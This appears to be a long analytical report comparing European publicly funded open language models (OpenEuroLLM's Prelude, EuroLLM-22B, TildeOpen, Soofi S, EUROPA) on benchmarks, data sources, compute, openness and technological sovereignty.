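Overlap between test questions and training data matters because a model trained on a test's questions can reproduce the answers. The consortium removed the English test questions from the training data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). It acknowledges that the German results are less reliable. Since most of the training data is public, outsiders can at least search it for German test questions, which they cannot do for Qwen3.5 or Llama.

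Prelude's wins over EuroLLM and Apertus are more meaningful than those over Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1. Olmo 3 was trained mainly on English text, so a multilingual model should beat it in German, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. EuroLLM and Apertus are recent, multilingual and about the same size as Prelude. Outperforming them suggests that the consortium's data work was effective, although the consortium chose and ran the tests itself.

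The multilingual tests also measure different things. Belebele tests reading comprehension of short passages, and MultiBLiMP checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Global MMLU consists mostly of translated exam questions, many of them from the United States. INCLUDE uses questions from exams originally written in each language, so it is the best of the four for measuring knowledge of the country. A public office choosing a model should check the INCLUDE score in its own language before any average.

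The comparison with Qwen3.5 9B is awkward for the sovereignty argument because Alibaba publishes that model's weights. A German ministry that only wants the best small base model for German could download Qwen3.5 and keep it forever. Prelude's advantage is that users can find out what data it was trained on. KIberblick notes that Prelude's page includes the training data summary required by the EU's AI Act, and that open data helps companies that have to check the data's origin and legal status. That may outweigh a few points on a test for a bank or a health authority, but it won't for many other users.

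### Where the parts come from

Prelude is a European model in the sense that Europeans trained it on a European machine. Most of what they used came from elsewhere.

| Part | Origin | If the foreign supplier stopped cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors (US) | Installed chips would keep working, but Europe could not buy more |
| Supercomputer | Built by Bull (France), run by Cineca (Italy) | No direct effect, apart from the chips inside |
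| Training software | Based on Nvidia's Megatron (US), open source | Existing copies would keep working |
| Architecture | Follows Alibaba's Qwen 3 (China) | The published design would remain usable |
| English text | Largely American collections, including Nemotron-CC, DCLM and Olmo-mix | Existing copies would remain, without updates |
| Text in other languages | Partly European, from HPLT and MultiSynt | European teams could continue their own collections |
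| Tokenizer | Trained by the consortium | No effect |
| Staff | Based in Europe, although AMD owns one lead partner | AMD could assign its engineers to other work |
| Distribution | Hugging Face, GitHub and Weights & Biases (US) | The consortium would have to move the files and logs |

Sedlák, in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, reports where the Leonardo supercomputer and its chips come from. The chips are the only foreign part that Europe can't copy or replace soon. Using LUMI instead would only replace Nvidia's chips with AMD's.

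Using Qwen 3's architecture creates little dependency on China. The consortium copied the layout, which has 36 layers of a certain width connected in a certain way, but trained its own weights, which Alibaba cannot change or disable. If Alibaba stopped publishing, the consortium could keep using the design or choose another, since the designs of most language models this size differ only in details.

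Data is a more serious dependency than it seems, because web text ages. The consortium can keep its copies of Nemotron-CC and DCLM, but Prelude's knowledge already stops at the end of 2025, and a model trained in 2028 will need newer English text. HPLT also collects English, and the names of several small trial models suggest that the consortium has tested it as a substitute. But nothing matched Nvidia's collection in the 2025 comparisons. Europe could probably still train a model after switching, with some loss of quality.

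Distribution is the easiest weakness to fix. The project promises European independence but keeps its weights, code and training logs on three American platforms. These platforms are convenient because developers look for models there, and EuroHPC's centres could host copies at almost no cost.

Prelude falls well short of self-sufficiency, mainly because of the foreign chips. It does much better on the freedom to switch, since the consortium could replace or keep using nearly every other foreign part.

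### What was missing in December

The consortium released Prelude without the data from its final training phase, which it was still preparing for publication. That phase covered about two trillion tokens, a fifth of the total, and developers often reserve their best text for this phase. GeekRadar notes that researchers can compare the model before and after the phase but cannot yet reconstruct the whole training run. Under the naming scheme the G7 ministers agreed on, Prelude will qualify for the top level, "Open Source AI with Open Data", only once that data is published.

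The instruction-following version had also not yet been released, though some trials are already public. One, described by FriendliAI, used 920,552 examples from Tulu 3, an American collection, and 161,644 from EuroBlocks, a multilingual set from the EuroLLM team. The consortium has also translated over five million examples from the instruction data of Olmo 3. European chatbots built this way will learn how to respond to users largely from American examples.

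The consortium's work on instruction data does not depend on Prelude. In *Qwen3.5-9B-EU-SFT*, birgermoell, a contributor to that work, trained Qwen3.5 9B on LUMI with a mix of such data and raised its accuracy on a set of European-language tasks from 59.3% to 68.1%. The same contributor published the tasks, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that Europe can use its own data and machines to improve a Chinese model for European languages, and could do the same for whichever open model is best next year.

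A larger model with 32 billion parameters is next. OpenEuroLLM's project page describes it as "in its opening bars", and *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that training has begun and that the consortium is publishing checkpoints as it proceeds. If the model trains on ten trillion tokens, as Prelude did, it will need about 4.3 million A100 GPU-hours at the same efficiency, or nearly six months on 1,024 GPUs. At €2 an hour, that computing time would be worth about €8.5 million. It would also use up to two-fifths of the strategic allocation, though this estimate treats hours on all four supercomputers as equal when the newer machines have faster chips.

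## Four other European attempts: EuroLLM, TildeOpen, Soofi S and EUROPA

OpenEuroLLM is one of several European teams that train open models with public support. The teams behind EuroLLM, TildeOpen and Soofi S have published large models, and the EUROPA consortium is building a much larger one. These teams differ in how many organisations share the work and how many languages they aim to cover, so they offer some evidence on whether OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners are too many.

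### EuroLLM-22B

EuroLLM-22B, released in February 2026, has 22.6 billion parameters. The team's technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), lists 13 affiliations, including Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the University of Edinburgh, CentraleSupélec near Paris and the translation company TransPerfect. Some authors did the work while employed at Unbabel, so the group that trained the model was probably smaller than the list suggests. EU research grants and Portugal's recovery plan paid for part of the project, and EuroHPC provided supercomputer time.

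The model covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Norwegian, Ukrainian, Arabic and Chinese. The team trained it on about four trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts the training computation at 5.4 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the estimate for Prelude. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on two and a half times as much text, but Prelude is smaller and therefore cheaper to run.

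EuroLLM-22B has an instruction-following version, which Prelude lacked at its release. The table shows how instruction-following models score in the EU's official languages on translated exam questions (MMMLU) and translation (WMT24++).

| Model | Developer's base | Exam questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | Europe | 65.6 | 83.9 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 61.7 | 76.0 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | France | 76.0 | 79.7 |
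| Gemma 3 27B | US | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | China | 80.6 | 82.2 |

EuroLLM-22B translates as well as Google's Gemma and better than Mistral's model, but it does much worse than either on exam questions. This fits the team's background in machine translation and its training text, which included millions of translated sentence pairs. EuroLLM-22B is a good European option for a public office that needs a translator it can run itself, but the other two models are much better for general questions.

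The EuroLLM team says its base model trails Apertus in tests partly because Apertus trained on more text, 15 trillion tokens. But the team also improved its own model considerably while keeping a similar base. The February version scored 46.8 on a harder multilingual exam, up from 39.3 for an earlier preview. The main change was a new set of 10.6 million example instructions and answers, and the team used Chinese and American open models to write many of the answers. Prelude's value as an assistant will also depend heavily on work done after the main training run.

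EuroLLM is close to fully open. Its team releases the weights, the training and evaluation code, the multilingual web text and the instruction data, and took most of the remaining text from public collections. Its list of releases doesn't include intermediate checkpoints, which OpenEuroLLM publishes.

### TildeOpen

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, built TildeOpen on its own. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Tilde received support from an EU competition called the Large AI Grand Challenge, a EuroHPC computing award and Latvia's recovery plan. Training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours on 768 AMD chips of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, which works out to about 81 days.

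Bergmanis and colleagues justify the project by claiming that "nearly 170 million Europeans" have a first language that existing models represent only partially or poorly. They give no source for the number, which combines speakers of languages that models handle passably with speakers of languages they handle badly. They also concede that commercial models hosted overseas do better. The claim is therefore strongest as an argument about sovereignty, because many speakers of smaller languages can get good AI only by renting it from a foreign company.

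Tilde argues that other European models limit the share of English but do little for the smallest languages. It says an earlier EuroLLM gave about half its training text to English and only 9% to all the European languages outside the five largest Western ones. Tilde tried to correct this in three ways.

TildeOpen's developers began by adjusting the text they built the tokenizer from until the same content took about the same number of tokens in each of 17 "focus" languages, most of them Slavic, Baltic or Finno-Ugric. Otherwise, fewer pages of Latvian than of German would fit into the model's context.

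Next, Tilde repeated texts in scarce languages up to two and a half times. This increased the Latvian text from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion, but the Maltese text only from 0.5 billion to 1.1 billion, compared with 177 billion for German. English, code and mathematics make up about 34% of the final mix, compared with 80% of Prelude's.

The developers also varied the mix of languages during training. The first 150 billion tokens and the last 500 billion contained roughly equal amounts of each language. In between, the mix was closer to the proportions of the available text, to make use of the large amounts of German and French.

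TildeOpen did well where its method should help. It chose the grammatical sentence 99.0% of the time on MultiBLiMP, compared with 96.4% for a preview of EuroLLM-22B and 95.7% for Google's Gemma 2. It also led on reading comprehension. Professional editors marked mistakes in texts the models wrote. In Latvian, per 100 words, they found fewer than one mistake from TildeOpen, three from EuroLLM and almost ten from Gemma 2. In Estonian, TildeOpen made just over half as many mistakes as EuroLLM. The trial was small, with two editors per language and between 2,000 and 4,000 words from each model, but the differences in Latvian are large enough to take seriously.

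On tests of knowledge, however, TildeOpen trailed Gemma 2. It scored 59.9% on translated American exam questions, compared with 59.3% for EuroLLM and 69.3% for Gemma 2. On national exams in their original languages, it scored 66.6%, compared with 62.5% for EuroLLM and 71.2% for Gemma 2. Bergmanis and colleagues note that TildeOpen was trained on only two trillion tokens, half as many as EuroLLM, and conclude that merely adding text does not add knowledge. The EuroLLM team expects more text to help if it is of high quality, so the two teams may disagree less than they seem to.

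Tilde releases the weights and describes its data sources in detail, but it doesn't publish the assembled training text, so TildeOpen is an open-weight model rather than a fully open one. It is also a base model, which the developers had so far tuned only for translation. Its 34 languages include every official EU language except Greek. To keep out state propaganda, the developers removed about 5% of the Russian documents by dropping groups of texts with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics. Such a coarse filter also removes honest writing on those subjects, but Tilde documented the choice, so users who disagree with it can at least take it into account.

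### Soofi S

Soofi S, published in July 2026, covers only German and English. The German AI Association coordinates the project, and its partners are research institutes, universities and two start-ups, ten organisations in all. TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe* puts the funding at €20 million from the German economy ministry until July 2026, almost the same as the EU's grant to OpenEuroLLM. DFKI's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* traces the ministry's money to NextGenerationEU, the EU's recovery fund.

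#### Why only part of the model works at a time

Soofi S is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, whereas a "dense" model such as Prelude uses nearly all of them. Many of Soofi S's layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks six of them for each token. Two more experts process every token. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the model therefore uses only 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for any one token.

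This design saves arithmetic, since the work per token depends on how many parameters are active, while a larger total lets the model store more. The design doesn't save memory, because the router may choose any expert for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, Soofi S takes up 63 gigabytes, compared with 18 for Prelude, so it needs a data-centre chip or several smaller ones.

Soofi S makes up for some of this on long documents. Most of its layers that relate words to one another keep a running summary of fixed size, and only six of the 52 layers keep a record of every earlier token. At 256,000 tokens, that record takes about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 39 for Prelude. In a test on one chip with 32 documents of 40,000 tokens each, Soofi S produced text about nine times as fast as Mistral's dense 14-billion-parameter model. That speed would matter more to a company with many users than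 the size of the file.

#### The same computing as Prelude

The team trained Soofi S on 26.7 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count towards the number of operations:

6 × 3.2 billion × 26.7 trillion ≈ 5.1 × 10²³ operations

The estimate for Prelude was 5.5 × 10²³. Soofi S uses about a third as many parameters per token but was trained on nearly three times as many tokens, so the two totals are similar. The run took about 253,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips between 24 March and 13 May 2026. That is roughly a fifth of the hours estimated for Prelude, because a B200 is several times faster than the older A100s in Leonardo. Even at an assumed €5 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost less than €1.3 million.

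The two teams differed most in how they used their computing. Based on the shares that Droste and colleagues give, Soofi S was trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens of German, compared with Prelude's two trillion for all of its 35 or so languages other than English. Much of the German was translated, synthetic or repeated, because good German text also ran out. The Soofi S team trained on one collection of the best German web pages more than eight times and bought access to 916 newspaper and trade-press archives.

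#### Results

The table shows the averages that Droste and colleagues report for base models.

| Model | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B (US) | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 68.9 | 76.7 |
| Alia 40B (Spain) | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia, US) | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, US) | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba, China) | 81.3 | 87.6 |

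Soofi S beats the other European models in the table by a wide margin and matches Gemma 3 in German, though Qwen3.5 is better in both languages. It ties with Qwen3.5 on the German exam questions in INCLUDE. It is weakest at competition mathematics in German, where it scores 56.0 against Qwen3.5's 76.5.

The test results call for caution because the training data included reworded practice questions from 25 collections of test questions. Other developers do this too, but it improves results on similar tests. The data also mistakenly included reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA's only file is labelled "train", so the team's software treated it as training data. The score rose so gradually during training that nobody on the team noticed. Outsiders found the error by reading the published dataset, and the team then removed GPQA from its results.

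#### A German model on an Nvidia base

Soofi S depends on Nvidia at almost every step. The team copied the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and used Nvidia's tokenizer and training software. Most of the English text, code and mathematics came from Nvidia's public datasets. Deutsche Telekom runs the data centre in Munich, but it built it together with Nvidia and filled it with Nvidia's chips.

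Droste and colleagues call the model sovereign because it was trained in Germany under European rules. That claim is weak if sovereignty means self-sufficiency, but stronger if it means freedom to switch, since Nvidia can't take back software and data it has already published. The team also had a practical reason to copy the design, because common software for running models already supported it.

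Because Soofi S copied Nemotron 3 Nano, the German contribution is unusually easy to measure. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano in German and 0.6 points higher in English, and the difference comes mostly from the choice of training text. The improvement is real, but an organisation might have got part of it for much less money by training Nvidia's weights further on German.

Soofi S is nearly as open as Prelude. The team committed to releasing weights, selected checkpoints, code and an exact account of every data source. It can't share the newspaper archives, which make up 1.3% of the text in the main training phase. It estimates that others can reconstruct about 99% of the mixture. That meets the Open Source Initiative's definition but not a standard that requires all the data.

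### EUROPA

The Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026. EuroHPC JU (2026) asked for models with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters and recommended a mixture-of-experts design. On 19 June, the Commission announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model is to be open source, cover all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

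The consortium's prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's entire computing capacity for one year, according to Domyn (2026). Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn declined to disclose the project's other funding to Reuters. Domyn's investors include the Abu Dhabi company G42 and European and American financial firms.

heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists earlier Domyn models of 263 billion and 355 billion parameters. Domyn's partners are two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS, which also helped build Soofi S.

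By late October the plan had grown to about 500 billion parameters, with a release in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (roughly, "Europe's AI autonomy project EUROPA takes on the US and Chinese tech giants"; 葉, 2026). The release date fits the promise by Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, to release the model within a year of the award. The only model Domyn had published since then was Domyn Edge, which has four billion parameters. Domyn trained it on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens, so the company can at least run a long training job on a EuroHPC machine.

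If the larger model activates a tenth of its 500 billion parameters, the same share as Soofi S, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the run would take roughly 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times Prelude's total. It would use about ten million GPU-hours on A100 chips at the efficiency assumed for Prelude, as much as OpenEuroLLM's whole strategic allocation. Newer chips would need far fewer hours, so EUROPA's award may well be enough.

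It is much less clear that the resulting model would be at the forefront. The same run would use less than a twentieth of the 10²⁶ operations in China's proposed export controls, and Kimi K3 already has more than five times as many parameters. Sharka argues that Europe has the computing it needs because training a model takes far less than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Training does take less, but the leading companies also use a lot of computing for experiments and for the training that follows the main run.

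Sharka has promised that the model will be "fully open-source and reproducible", which would require publishing the training data. He also plans to obtain data from governments and other institutions. These bodies may have text that no web collection contains, such as administrative records in Maltese, but may not let Domyn publish it. The consortium could then face the same choice the Soofi team faced with its newspaper archives.

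### The European Future AI Lab

On 2 December 2026, as OpenEuroLLM was releasing Prelude, seven countries launched a larger effort in Paris, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the participants as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission. EFAI will combine public computing with private investment to create a non-profit research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as over €1 billion and the start of operations as the second quarter of 2027.

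Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The public share consists at least partly of computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts this computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year, but it is a weak source because it is an AI-written summary of a French news story. If the figure is right, each year EFAI will get about ten times OpenEuroLLM's strategic allocation.

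Le Fil IA describes EFAI as an open laboratory for research into new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. It is unclear whether EFAI will release its model weights. Open research can mean only published papers, which help other scientists but don't give a ministry a model to run. EFAI might still reduce Europe's dependence on foreign research if it finds a better architecture than the ones European teams now copy from Nvidia, Meta and Alibaba.

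### Do smaller teams do better?

The table compares the four projects with OpenEuroLLM. The numbers of operations are estimates.

| | OpenEuroLLM (Prelude) | EuroLLM-22B | TildeOpen | Soofi S | EUROPA (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 20 partners | Smaller consortium | One company | 10 partners | Domyn and two Fraunhofer institutes |
| Public support | €20.65 million from the EU, national funds, EuroHPC time | EU and Portuguese grants, EuroHPC time | EU and Latvian grants, EuroHPC time | €20 million | EuroHPC time |
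| Languages | 35 or 36 | 35 | 34 | 2 | 24 |
| Parameters | 9.1 billion | 22.6 billion | 30 billion | 31.6 billion, 3.2 billion active | About 500 billion |
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 4 trillion | 2 trillion | 26.7 trillion | – |
| Operations | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 5.1 × 10²³ | – |
| Openness | Full, once the last data is out | Nearly full | Weights | Nearly full | Full, as promised |

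Critics of OpenEuroLLM can point to TildeOpen's clean Latvian and Soofi S's German scores, but these cases support a narrow aim more clearly than a small team. Ten organisations built Soofi S, which differs from OpenEuroLLM in covering two languages instead of 35. TildeOpen is the only model here that one organisation built alone. It writes its focus languages very well but is no better than EuroLLM on translated exams. OpenEuroLLM's own tests also put Prelude ahead of EuroLLM's nine-billion-parameter model in German, although a smaller team built the EuroLLM model.

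Even that conclusion is tentative, because so much else differs. The amount of training text varies by a factor of 13. Soofi S benefited from Nvidia's synthetic data and from newspapers that a fully open project could not have used. Each team also chose its own tests. Droste and colleagues finished theirs before Prelude came out, and Tilde compared its model with a preview of EuroLLM-22B. Only the amount of computing is nearly the same across the finished models, so a lack of it can't explain why Prelude trails in any one language.

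A narrow aim also risks neglecting small languages, which test averages don't show. Germany could find €20 million for German, but nobody is likely to spend as much on Maltese or Irish. If every country paid only for its own language, speakers of the smallest languages would depend on whatever foreign companies chose to offer.

The teams also share members or data, so they are not really rivals. Fraunhofer IAIS belongs to OpenEuroLLM, Soofi and EUROPA, and the start-up ellamind belongs to OpenEuroLLM and Soofi. Soofi's German text includes web pages from HPLT and translations from MultiSynt, both of which are also sources for Prelude. EuroLLM and TildeOpen used HPLT's text too. It would be sensible for the large consortium, which has speakers of many languages, to handle multilingual data and tests, and for smaller groups to train models for particular languages and uses.
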